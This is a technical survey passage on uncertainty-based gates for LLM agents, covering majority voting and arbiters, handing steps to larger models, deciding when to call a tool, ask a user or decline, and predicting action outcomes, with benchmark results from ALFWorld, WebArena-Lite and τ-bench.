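On Online-Mind2Web, the gain of 11.8 points over majority voting is too large to be due to chance, although each method was run only once. The arbiter alone added 7.2 of those points. The gate added the other 4.6, which could be due to chance with 300 tasks. On WebArena-Lite, the arbiter alone added only 0.4 points, and the gate added another 2.8 on average over the thresholds.

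On WebArena-Lite, the gated agent used 12% fewer tokens than majority voting, even though it sometimes calls an arbiter and majority voting never does. This is probably because better choices led to shorter runs. The gated agent still used about four times as many tokens as an agent that samples only one action.

The margin gate also helped other models on WebArena-Lite. With Qwen3.5-122B, it reached 40.6%, against 35.8% for an arbiter at every step and 34.5% for majority voting, which did no better than a single sample. The gain was smaller with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, where the gate reached 44.0%, against 43.2% for an arbiter at every step and 42.2% for majority voting.

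### When the arbiter overrules a good majority

The gate may work because an arbiter sometimes overrules a correct majority. In one WebArena-Lite task, the agent had to find "Meat Substitutes" in an online grocery shop. The category was further down the page, and nine of ten sampled actions were to scroll down. The arbiter chose the tenth, a click on "Pantry Staples", and the run failed. With majority voting, the agent completed the task.

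To see how common this was, Lee and colleagues examined 495 runs with an arbiter at every step. They looked for steps where the arbiter overruled a majority with a margin above 0.7:

| Overruled strong majorities in the run | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| One | 36.6% |
| Two or more | 29.6% |

Runs with at least one such override succeeded 35.0% of the time, 11.9 percentage points less than runs with none. A difference at least this large would occur about 2.6% of the time if overrides and success were unrelated.

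This comparison is observational, so it cannot show that the overrides caused the failures. Longer runs have more steps where an override can happen, and hard tasks tend to produce both long runs and failures. That alone could produce the steady fall in the table. Lee and colleagues report that the pattern held in all five categories of website, but they do not compare runs of the same length.

They also compared the arbiter with majority voting on tasks grouped by average vote entropy. The arbiter did 4.4 points worse on tasks with entropy of at most 0.3 and about 4 to 6 points better on tasks with higher entropy. The gate experiments are better evidence of cause because the researchers controlled when the arbiter could intervene. Withholding it from steps with high agreement raised success on both benchmarks and with all three models, though usually by only a few points.

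The overrides in the table cannot fully explain those gains. With five samples, the strongest majority an arbiter can overrule is 4–1, a margin of 0.6, because a unanimous vote leaves no other candidate. Overrides at margins above 0.7 therefore require more samples, as in the 9–1 vote in the grocery shop. With five samples, the gate's benefit must come from protecting weaker majorities.

### Handing a step to a larger model

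An arbiter that uses the same model may share the mistakes of the samples it judges. *ReDAct* calls a more capable model instead. Its main test used Qwen3-80B as the small model and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the large one. The small model plays ALFWorld, the text-based household game, in two calls per step. In the first call it writes its reasoning, and in the second it receives that reasoning and must output exactly one command from a list of those available.

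The gate scores only the command. For a command of $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ after a prompt $x$, the score that worked best is

$$U = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

which is the average surprise per token. *ReDAct* calls it perplexity, although perplexity usually means the exponential of this number. The two put steps in the same order. If a command has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the score is $(0.105 + 0.693 + 0.105)/3$, or about 0.30. A command whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9 scores 0.105.

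If the score is above the threshold, the large model takes over for that step only. The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice games, aiming for an average of five calls to the large model per game.

To find out whether the uncertainty score mattered, they also ran a version that handed over steps at random. These are the results over 400 games:

| Method | Success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
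| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Random handovers to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Handovers when perplexity is high | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

The perplexity gate sent about 15% of steps to the large model and matched that model's success rate at about a third of the cost. The standard deviations of the two success rates, 1.1 and 1.9 points, are too large to show that the gate did better.

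Random handovers produced 8.7 of the 12.5 points that the perplexity gate gained over the small model, with almost the same number of handovers (1,487 at random, 1,447 with the gate). Most of the gain therefore came from calling the large model occasionally, regardless of what triggered the call, perhaps because occasional good moves are enough to get a small model out of a loop.

The 3.8-point gap between the perplexity gate and random handovers could be due to chance, since the success rate with random handovers has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. However, *ReDAct* reports that guided handovers beat random ones for every pair of models tested, both in ALFWorld and in MiniGrid, a grid puzzle where the agent must find a key and open a door. In MiniGrid, with Qwen3-80B and GPT-5.2, the perplexity gate succeeded in 95.0% of games with 697 handovers, while random handovers succeeded in 93.0%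 with 892. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 99.0%, so the gate does not always match the large model.

In ALFWorld, the perplexity gate cost more than random handovers even though it called the large model slightly less often. Its calls came later in the games, when the history was longer, so the large model processed 4.2 million input tokens instead of 3.2 million. *ReDAct* explains that the small model becomes less certain as it goes further down a wrong path. The gate is therefore partly detecting mistakes the small model has already made, and the large model often takes over after they have damaged the game.

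### Token probabilities against repeated samples

Before choosing a score, the *ReDAct* researchers compared 15 measures of uncertainty on 2,411 steps from 100 ALFWorld games. GPT-5.2 labelled 1,555 of the steps as good and 856 as bad. Three of the measures need only the token probabilities from a single reply. The other 12 compare several sampled replies, and the best of those reached an AUROC of 0.671. The table gives the three single-reply measures and the two sampling measures closest to next-action disagreement:

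| Measure | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct meanings | Repeated samples | 0.545 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated samples | 0.665 |
| Perplexity | One reply | 0.684 |
| Sequence probability (total surprise instead of the average) | One reply | 0.704 |
| Mean token entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability at each token) | One reply | 0.710 |

Measures from a single reply did better than measures from repeated samples and took a fraction of the computation. The number of distinct meanings was little better than guessing. Unlike entropy, it is the same for a 4–1 split and a 3–2 split.

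Because of this comparison, *ReDAct* uses token probabilities in its final gate, and it does not test an agent that hands over steps when its samples disagree. The success rates in ALFWorld are therefore evidence for handing over uncertain steps, but not for measuring uncertainty by sampling. A higher AUROC also does not guarantee a better gate, since perplexity had the lowest AUROC of the three single-reply measures but the best success rates.

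Sampling does poorly in this game because a command must match an entry in the list exactly, so each action has only one wording. The token probabilities already determine how often the model would choose each action, and sampling several times only gives a noisy estimate of those frequencies. On the open web, one action can have many wordings, so the probability of any one wording may be low even when the model strongly favors that action.

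The test in *ReDAct* also used a weak form of sampling. The prompt for each command already contains the model's reasoning, so all the sampled commands follow from the same reasoning. CATTS samples new reasoning with each action, so it can detect when different reasoning leads to different actions. The AUROC of 0.665 in *ReDAct* is therefore little evidence of how well vote entropy would work in CATTS.

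GPT-5.2 labeled the steps. It was told to mark a step as bad if it repeated an earlier action for no benefit, went back to a place the agent had already searched, or had nothing to do with the task, and to mark any reasonable exploration as good. The test therefore mostly measured how well each score detects aimless steps. An agent stuck in a loop may propose the same useless action in every sample, and its disagreement would then be zero.

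Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, did test handovers triggered by disagreement among sampled actions. The small model was Qwen2.5-1.5B and the large one was Qwen2.5-7B, both much smaller than the models in *ReDAct*. They worked through 100 tasks with simulated calendars, email, files and search, which took 4.1 steps on average:

| Method | Success | Steps handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 48.0% | 0% |
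| Random handovers | 60.0% | 30% |
| Handovers when samples disagree | 66.0% | 38% |
| Trained gate | 69.0% | 30% |
| Large model alone | 82.0% | 100% |

Some of the sampling gate's lead comes from handing over more steps than the random gate. If random handovers kept helping at the same rate, they would reach about 63% at 38% of steps, so disagreement would add about 3 points. In a separate test on 52 single-step tasks, Younesi set both methods to hand over 30.8% of steps. The sampling gate succeeded on 78.8% of tasks and random handovers on 74.7%, a difference of about two tasks. Both results favour disagreement over random handovers, but neither test is large enough to be conclusive.

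The trained gate combines several signals, including token probabilities, agreement among samples, whether the command has the format that the tool requires, earlier errors in the run, and how much damage the action could do. It outperformed the sampling gate by 3 points on the longer tasks, with a 95% interval from −5 to 11. Removing sample agreement from its inputs did not change its success rate on the single-step tasks (82.7% both ways), apparently because the other signals already contained most of the useful information.

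In the same single-step tasks, a gate that used only token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.565, far below the 0.684 to 0.710 in *ReDAct*. The models, tasks and action formats all differ, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap. A developer who can get token probabilities should try them first, because they come with the reply and need no extra computation, but should check them on the agent's own steps before relying on them.

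### A mistake that the larger model can fix

Handing work to a larger model helps only if that model would do better, however well a score predicts the small model's mistakes. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) makes this distinction for single questions. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. Choosing which questions to hand over by semantic entropy gave accuracy up to nine points higher than choosing at random.

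They describe how the benefit depends on difficulty:

| Difficulty | Small model | Large model | Does a handover help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Right | Right | No |
| Medium | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| High | Wrong | Wrong | No |

Disagreement among the small model's samples may be greatest on the hardest questions, where handing over to the large model is useless. The samples contain no direct information about what the large model knows. On PopQA, which includes questions about obscure facts, both models often lacked the necessary knowledge. Pishehvar and colleagues stopped evaluating their signals there because even a perfect choice of questions to hand over would have gained too little.

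Handing steps to the large model also gains little when the small model is nearly as good. Younesi repeated the single-step test with a 3-billion-parameter model that succeeded on 88.5% of tasks alone, against 92.3% for the large model. When about half of the steps went to the large model, the agent succeeded on 90.4% of tasks with a trained gate and 90.8% with random choice.

Pishehvar and colleagues also recommend comparing any uncertainty signal with a simple estimate of difficulty. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, they found that a rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question worked just as well as semantic entropy, which had seemed effective. For an agent, the corresponding rule might be to hand late steps to the stronger model, since the perplexity gate in *ReDAct* mostly fired late in ALFWorld games. *ReDAct* compares its gate only with random handovers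 spread evenly over the game, so some of the gate's advantage could come from timing alone.

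## How does an agent decide to call a tool, ask a person or decline to act?

A larger model cannot help when the agent needs information that no model contains, such as a traveller's seat preference or the current status of a booking. The agent then has to look it up, ask somebody, or leave the task undone. Early systems tried these responses in a fixed order. Several systems from 2026 first try to identify what kind of information is missing.

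### A tool first, then a person

*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) presents UALA, a question-answering system. Its model first answers from memory. If that answer is too uncertain, the model searches Wikipedia or Google and answers again. If the new answer is also too uncertain, a person takes over.

In the sampling version, the model gives its most likely answer $a_*$ and then nine more answers at a temperature of 0.7. The uncertainty is the share of the nine that differ from the first:

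$$u = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \mathbb{1}[a_i \neq a_*]$$

If six of the nine match the first answer, $u$ is 3/9, or 0.33. Unlike vote entropy, this score does not depend on whether the other three agree with one another. Another version of UALA uses less compute by calculating uncertainty from the token probabilities of a single answer. Both versions use a threshold set on practice questions.

Han and colleagues tested UALA with a 2023 ChatGPT model on 500 questions from HotpotQA, where the model usually has to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles:

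| Method | Correct answers | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from memory, with reasoning | 34.8% | 0 |
| Majority vote over nine answers from memory | 39.4% | 0 |
| ReAct, using tools for every question | 32.0% | 2,114 |
| UALA, single-pass version | 38.2% | 403 |
| UALA, sampling version | 39.8% | 1,183 |

Both versions beat ReAct with far fewer tool calls. But ReAct did worse than answering from memory, so some of UALA's gain came from using the tools less. The sampling version beat a plain majority vote by only two questions out of 500. Its score rose to 41.3% when it could return to its first answer after a search ended without an answer. The gate had a clearer advantage on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 63.8% against 58.5% for the majority vote.

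UALA samples answers, so it measures disagreement only about the content of the final action, not about earlier actions such as which article to open. The researchers also simulated the person in the experiment. When the answer was still uncertain after a search, they substituted the correct answer from the dataset, which raised the single-pass version from 38.2% to 41.4%. This gain is an upper limit because a real person would sometimes be wrong.

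### Asking when several options survive

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a gate for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. KnowNo keeps every option whose letter the model gives a probability above a threshold, and asks a person unless exactly one option remains.

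The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, which uses practice scenarios with known right answers. For each of $N$ scenarios, let $f_i$ be the probability that the model gave to the right option, and let $\kappa_i = 1 - f_i$. Let $\hat q$ be the value in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$ when the $\kappa_i$ are sorted from smallest to largest, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error rate. In a new scenario, the agent keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$.

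Suppose that in nine practice scenarios the model gave the right option these probabilities:

$$0.95,\ 0.90,\ 0.85,\ 0.80,\ 0.70,\ 0.60,\ 0.45,\ 0.30,\ 0.10$$

With an acceptable error rate of 20%, the position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$. The eighth-smallest $\kappa$ is 0.70, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.30 to survive. The robot's decision then depends on the new probabilities:

| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | All others together | Options that survive | Response |
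|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Plastic bowl | Proceed |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Both bowls | Ask |

If the acceptable error rate is 10% instead, the position is 9 and the threshold falls to 0.10. Both bowls meet that threshold in the first row as well, so the robot has to ask.

The method works because the new scenario comes from the same source as the practice scenarios, so its $\kappa$ is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the practice values. In at least eight cases out of ten, it is no larger than the eighth-smallest practice value, so the method keeps the right option.

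This guarantees that the robot will choose the right step in at least $1-\epsilon$ of new scenarios, averaged over possible sets of practice scenarios. The success rate could be lower with a particular set, so Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a slightly stricter setting, which makes the guarantee hold for 99% of such sets. The guarantee assumes that new scenarios resemble the practice ones, that the person always picks the right option when it is offered, and that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly.

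KnowNo can meet its target success rate even when the language model's probabilities are inaccurate. In an office kitchen test with a target of 85%, it chose the right plan in 87% of scenarios with either Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5. It asked for help in 67% of scenarios with PaLM 2, but had to ask in 86% with GPT-3.5, whose multiple-choice answers were biased towards D and E.

The guarantee covers the plan but not its execution. In the same kitchen, the robot running PaLM 2 completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes chose the right step but failed to carry it out.

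Tasks with several steps need a different calculation. If an agent had an independent 85% chance of getting each step right, it would get ten steps right only about 20% of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because each action changes what the agent sees next. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one practice example and scores it by the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step. A task with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 scores 0.4. The resulting threshold applies at every step, and the right option remains among the options the agent keeps throughout the task with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$.

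KnowNo makes a robot more successful but has it ask more questions. In 50 trials with a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food in several steps. It made the right plan 76% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time, compared with 41% and 38% without help. However, it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule kept adding the most likely options until their total probability reached a fixed level. When this rule was tuned in simulation to match KnowNo's planning success, the arm asked at 72% of steps.

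KnowNo scores a list of options. Ren and colleagues also tried a version that asked the model the multiple-choice question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and used each option's share of the votes as its score. This worked well when the target was not too strict, but it took 20 times the computation, and sometimes the right option received no votes, so no threshold above zero could keep it. An agent that samples its next actions has the same problem, because a person choosing among the sampled actions will not see one that the model never proposed.

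### An unclear request or an unsure agent

KnowNo asks a person for help regardless of what causes the uncertainty. A person can say which flight they want. They may not know whether the ticket allows changes, but the agent can look that up.

Asking the model for two numbers takes the least compute of the ways to separate uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the action. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents state their *request uncertainty*, from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one missing critical details, and then their *action confidence*, the chance that the chosen action helps. An agent had to ask for clarification whenever its request uncertainty was 0.5 or more, but low action confidence did not trigger a question. The agent states both numbers in a single reply, so the method needs no repeated sampling.

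Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and in the household game ALFWorld. The question was whether agents would ask about the incomplete requests and leave the complete ones alone. Matsnev scored this by F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about. The averages over five models are below, with a row added for an agent that always asks:

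| Method | WebShop F1 | WebShop accuracy | ALFWorld F1 | ALFWorld accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One confidence score, kept in the history | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Two separate scores | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

The two scores clearly beat a single score. But in WebShop they were on average no better than a coin toss, although one model, GLM-4.7, judged 72% of the tasks correctly. In ALFWorld the agents could tell many incomplete requests from complete ones. F1 alone would not show this, because an agent that always asks gets almost the same F1.

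The extra instructions also seem to have made agents slightly worse at their tasks. Average success across all benchmarks fell from 28.6% with one confidence score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on what to do.

Sampled next actions can provide the same split without relying on the model's opinion of itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, have a model propose several readings of the user's goal and then sample actions for each reading. If $G$ is the reading, $a$ the next action and $h$ the history, then

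$$H(a \mid h) = I(a; G \mid h) + H(a \mid G, h)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next action. The first term on the right is the disagreement *between* readings of the goal, and the second is the average uncertainty *within* each reading. The formula has the same form as the one that separates ignorance from randomness, with readings in place of models of the world.

Suppose a traveller writes "move me to a later flight". In three of five readings the traveller wants to leave later today, and in the other two, tomorrow. Under each reading, the model assigns probability 1 to a single flight. Averaged over the readings, the two flights have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.67 nats. All of this entropy comes from disagreement between readings, so the agent should ask the traveller.

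Now suppose the traveller has named the flight, but the agent doesn't know whether the ticket allows changes. Under every reading, the model assigns probability 0.6 to changing the ticket and 0.4 to cancelling it and buying another. The entropy is again 0.67 nats, so ordinary next-action disagreement is the same in both cases. But all of the entropy now lies within each reading, so the agent should look up the fare rules.

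Li and colleagues' system, PROUR, asks the user a question when the disagreement between readings is above 0.25. If it isn't, PROUR checks the facts when the uncertainty within readings is above 0.20, and otherwise acts. It considers asking the user first because the goal may determine which facts matter. PROUR uses five readings and samples four actions for each. It then uses token probabilities to score every distinct action under every reading, for a total of 30 model calls per decision.

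Li and colleagues tested this with a small agent, Qwen3-8B, on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline:

| Method | Shop success | Airline success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% |
| Can only ask the user | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| Can only check facts | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% |
| Can do both, and a prompted model chooses | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% |
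| Can do both, and PROUR chooses | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% |

PROUR beat the prompted model by 2.4 points on average, a small gap given that there were only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. A direct test of the choices, on 240 airline steps labelled with the right response, is more convincing. PROUR had an average F1 of 0.74 across the three responses, compared with 0.54 for the prompted model.

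The wording of the question matters too. PROUR uses a separate small model to write its questions to the user and its requests for facts. Li and colleagues trained that model with a method adapted from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, which rewards questions for reducing uncertainty. When the same small model was used without this training, PROUR's average success fell to 22.5%, even though PROUR chose between asking and checking in the same way.

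Agents in τ-bench can find most of the information they lack without asking the user. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify 19,022 steps at which an agent lacked information, and checked its labels by hand. At 10.9% of these steps, the agent needed something only the user knew. At the other 89.1%, it could get what it needed by looking up a record, reading the company's rules, doing a calculation or rereading the conversation. At 645 of that second group of steps, the agent had asked the user for something it could have looked up. The proportions would probably be different for an agent that writes or designs something, because it can't look up the user's taste in a database.

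Uncertainty within a reading can arise even when no fact is missing. For example, an agent that is freeing disk space may be undecided between two harmless commands. The user's goal is clear, so all the uncertainty is within the readings, and PROUR's rule would make the agent check facts that don't matter. The unneeded check wastes a step but does no damage, because PROUR's checks only read data.

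### Comparing the available responses

An agent that should ask a question still has to decide what to ask about and when to stop asking. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) bases both decisions on a tool's parameters, the inputs that a call must supply. Its SAGE-Agent counts how many values each parameter could still have, rather than sampling the model's choices.

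Suppose a traveller has left open which of two flights to book and which of three cabin classes. There are six possible calls, and the agent treats them as equally likely, so its best guess has a 1/6 chance of being right. An answer about the cabin would leave two possible calls and raise that chance to 1/2. An answer about the flight would leave three and raise it to 1/3. The value of a question is the expected rise:

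$$\text{cabin: } \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{flight: } \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The agent asks about the cabin first. For each time it has already asked about a parameter, it subtracts 0.5 from the value of asking about it again. It stops asking when no question is worth more than a tenth of the current chance of being right.

A model can avoid unnecessary questions by counting possible values. If a user says "call Alex from work" and has two contacts called Alex, but only one with a work number, only one call is possible, so the model doesn't need to ask.

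Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, their own set of tasks with simulated users. On ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o got 59.7% of tool calls fully right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The strongest alternative, an agent with the tool descriptions in its prompt, got 55.7% right and asked 2.56 questions. SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request was already complete.

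The rule has two weaknesses. It treats all wrong calls as equally bad, whereas the value-of-information rule that Dong and colleagues use also takes the stakes into account. It also considers only questions to the user. Li and colleagues rebuilt SAGE-Agent on Qwen3-8B for τ-bench, where most of the missing information is in databases. It succeeded on 21.1% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for the agent alone and 28.2% for PROUR.

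Asking more questions does not always produce better results. The system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* also follows a value-of-information rule. In a test of household planning, its plans satisfied 56–59% of the simulated user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions reached 44% with about five times as many questions, and an agent that always asked scored about 6 points below the value-of-information system. In the same study, ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer, so extra reasoning does not replace an explicit rule.

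Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, compare questions with all the other things an agent could do. Their controller, SURE-Act, chooses among asking the user, searching, making a change that the agent can undo, and making one that it cannot. For each response $a$ in situation $x$, it estimates

$$Q(x,a) = p_{\text{success}} - \lambda\, c - \eta\, p_{\text{critical}}$$

where $c$ is the cost of the interaction and $p_{\text{critical}}$ is the chance that the agent will do something irreversible without permission. The weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set how much the cost and the danger count.

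For example, let $\lambda$ be 0.2 and $\eta$ be 1. Suppose acting at once has an 80% chance of success, a cost of 0.1 and a 15% chance of a critical error, while asking first has an 85% chance of success, a cost of 0.4 and a 2% chance of a critical error. Acting scores $0.80 - 0.02 - 0.15 = 0.63$ and asking scores $0.85 - 0.08 - 0.02 = 0.75$, so the controller asks.

To train the controller, Liu and colleagues saved 1,036 situations from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tasks that take several turns. They copied each situation, made the agent take each possible kind of action for one turn, and then let it finish the task on its own. This let them compare the outcomes of all these actions, whereas ordinary records show only the outcome of the action the agent took. One turn of caution did not prevent critical errors, which occurred in 4.3% of runs that started with a question and 3.7% of runs that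 started with an irreversible change. The two figures come from partly different situations, because an irreversible change was possible in only about a fifth of the saved situations.

SURE-Act improved the benchmark's overall score by up to 0.058. It beat a version of Suri and colleagues' rule by 0.15, but Liu and colleagues had adapted that rule to their own setup, so the comparison did not test the complete SAGE-Agent. Intervening too often could also hurt performance, because the training data cover one intervention followed by the agent's normal behaviour, and repeated interventions take the agent into situations that the controller has not seen. SURE-Act therefore stops intervening for the rest of the task once it has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row.

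### Training a model to choose its response

A developer who can train the model may not need a separate gate. When2Call, a benchmark for these decisions, gives a model four options: answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information, or say it cannot help. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the model for choosing the right one.

That can make uncertainty less useful as a warning. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in this way. The share of its wrong decisions made with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% before training to 70.2% after, so a gate based on uncertainty would have missed most of the trained model's mistakes.

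Zhou and colleagues changed the reward to keep right and wrong decisions apart. Their method, TRUST, computes the model's perplexity for each decision, which is lower when the model is more certain. The margin $m$ is the average perplexity of wrong decisions minus that of right ones. TRUST multiplies the reward for choosing the right kind of response by

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/0.1}}$$

An exact match is worth $3c$ points. If wrong decisions have an average perplexity of 1.3 and right ones 1.2, then $m$ is 0.1 and the match is worth 2.19 points. If the averages are swapped, it is worth only 0.81. The model therefore scores highest when it is right and is less uncertain about right decisions than wrong ones.

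The results on When2Call were:

| Training | Correct decisions | Hallucinated tool calls | Wrong direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% |

Ordinary training mostly replaced invented tool calls with answers the model should not have given. TRUST made correct decisions most often, although it invented tool calls three times as often as the model with ordinary training. On BFCL-V4, a broader test of tool use, TRUST scored 48.0 overall, compared with 39.0 for ordinary training.

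Suri and colleagues also used uncertainty as a training signal. They multiplied the reward for a tool call by the agent's certainty about the call, and the reward for a question by one minus that certainty. The reward was therefore highest for calls made with high certainty and questions asked with low certainty. Training with this reward raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on When2Call from 36.5% to 65.2%, while training with the unweighted reward raised it to 55.0%.

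Those figures are from the best of three training runs, with the model writing its reply freely. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model gave four prepared replies, the weighted reward reached 35.9% and the unweighted reward 38.4%. The training seems to have changed what the model writes more than how it ranks the alternatives.

### When to decline

Abstention is the remaining option when no available source can supply the missing information, or when the agent has no tool that can do the job. A gate can easily be designed without this option. When SAGE-Agent runs out of useful questions, it acts on its best guess. If the traveller never answers about the flight or the cabin, that guess has a 1/6 chance of being right. Acting on a guess may be acceptable for a restaurant search, but not for a nonrefundable ticket. KnowNo does allow for stopping, but only if someone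 is there to halt the robot when none of the options offered is right.

An agent can check whether it has reached this point by measuring disagreement again after each answer or lookup. If the samples still disagree after the user has replied and the records have come back, another question is unlikely to help. In Li and colleagues' tests, an agent limited to 16 uncertainty measurements per task succeeded slightly more often than one with no limit (29.4% against 28.2%). When disagreement remains, the agent can try the most frequently sampled action if it can undo that action. If it can't, and a mistake would be serious, it should decline and say what information it lacks.

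Disagreement among samples is not a reliable sign that a suitable tool is missing, because every sample may call the same unsuitable one. The agent has to compare the request with what its tools can do, and models can learn this to some extent. Part of BFCL-V4 tests whether a model avoids calling a tool when none of those available fits the request. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 79.2 on this part before training, 82.4 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 84.8 with TRUST.

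## How can disagreement among predicted outcomes hold back an action?

A gate on next-action disagreement lets a risky command through when every sample proposes it, as with the build cache. Predicting what the command will do gives the agent another chance to notice the risk.

### Predicting one action several times

Suppose a traveller wants an earlier flight, and the agent proposes to cancel the existing booking before making a new one. A gate on outcome disagreement would work like this:

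1. The program fixes the exact function call, including the booking number and every other input.
2. The world model receives the history and the call, reasons about them, and predicts the result. The program repeats this $K$ times from the same starting point.
3. The program clusters the predictions by what matters to the task.
4. It computes the vote entropy or the vote margin.
5. The gate chooses a response, using both the amount of disagreement and the content of the predictions.

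With $K = 10$, six predictions might be of a refund to the traveller's card, three of a travel voucher, and one of no compensation. The entropy depends on what the traveller cares about:

| What matters to the traveller | Votes per cluster | Vote entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the airline releases the seat | 10 | 0 |
| Whether they get anything back | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Whether they get cash back | 6, 4 | 0.67 |
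| Which kind of compensation they get | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and the same ten predictions, the agent could cancel the booking for a traveller who would accept a voucher but not for one who needs the cash.

The gate also needs the content of the predictions, because they can agree on a bad result:

| Predictions | Response |
|---|---|
| Nearly all acceptable | Execute the action |
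| Nearly all unacceptable | Choose another action |
| Split, and the agent can check the facts | Look before acting |
| Split, and the user knows the answer | Ask |
| Split, nothing can settle it, and a mistake would be permanent | Abstain |

Here the agent can read the fare rules, add them to the history and predict again. If the fare is refundable in cash, all ten predictions should now agree and the agent can cancel. If it is non-refundable, the predictions should also agree, but the agent should look for another way to change the flight.

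The program has to fix the action because the two kinds of disagreement otherwise mix. If the prompt asks only what will happen next, the model imagines a different action in each sample. For an outcome $O$, an action $A$ and a history $h$, the total spread is

$$H(O \mid h) = H(O \mid h, A) + I(O; A \mid h)$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty about the outcome once the action is known. The second comes from not knowing which action the agent will take. If the agent is equally likely to cancel the booking or change its date, and each action has one certain result, the first term is zero and the second is 0.69 nats. A gate on the total would stop the agent even though it can predict the result of either action. A vague action such as "sort out the booking" causes the same problem, because the model fills in the details differently each time.

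The mixing returns when the model predicts the final result of a task instead of the next observation. The program can keep the cancellation the same in every sample, but the model still has to predict everything the agent does afterwards, so the predictions may differ because of those later choices. The developer can avoid this by keeping the whole plan the same or by having the model predict only the next observation. However, the next observation may reveal too little. For example, a command that deletes a file usually prints nothing, even if someone needed the file.

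### Agreement as a reward in planning

Agreement among predicted outcomes appeared in language-model planning by 2023. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents RAP, in which one language model both proposes reasoning steps and predicts their results. A search algorithm uses these predictions to build a tree of possible steps, exploring branches with high rewards so far more often.

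In maths problems, RAP's actions are sub-questions and the predicted outcomes are their answers. The model answers the same sub-question several times, and the share of samples that give the most common answer counts towards that step's reward. If four of five answers are "12", the share is 0.8. RAP therefore samples outcomes repeatedly with the action fixed, as in the procedure above. But the share guides the search rather than gating actions, so the search can still follow a step with a low share if its other rewards are high enough.

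Generating repeated answers takes a lot of computation, so Hao and colleagues leave this reward out when the search simulates further steps to estimate a branch's value. They also don't use it in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, where RAP rewards likely actions and progress towards the goal, so RAP's 64% average success rate there isn't evidence that agreement among outcomes helps. In the maths problems, the predicted outcomes are intermediate answers, so an unreliable one can spoil only the solution.

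### Robots that act, ask or learn

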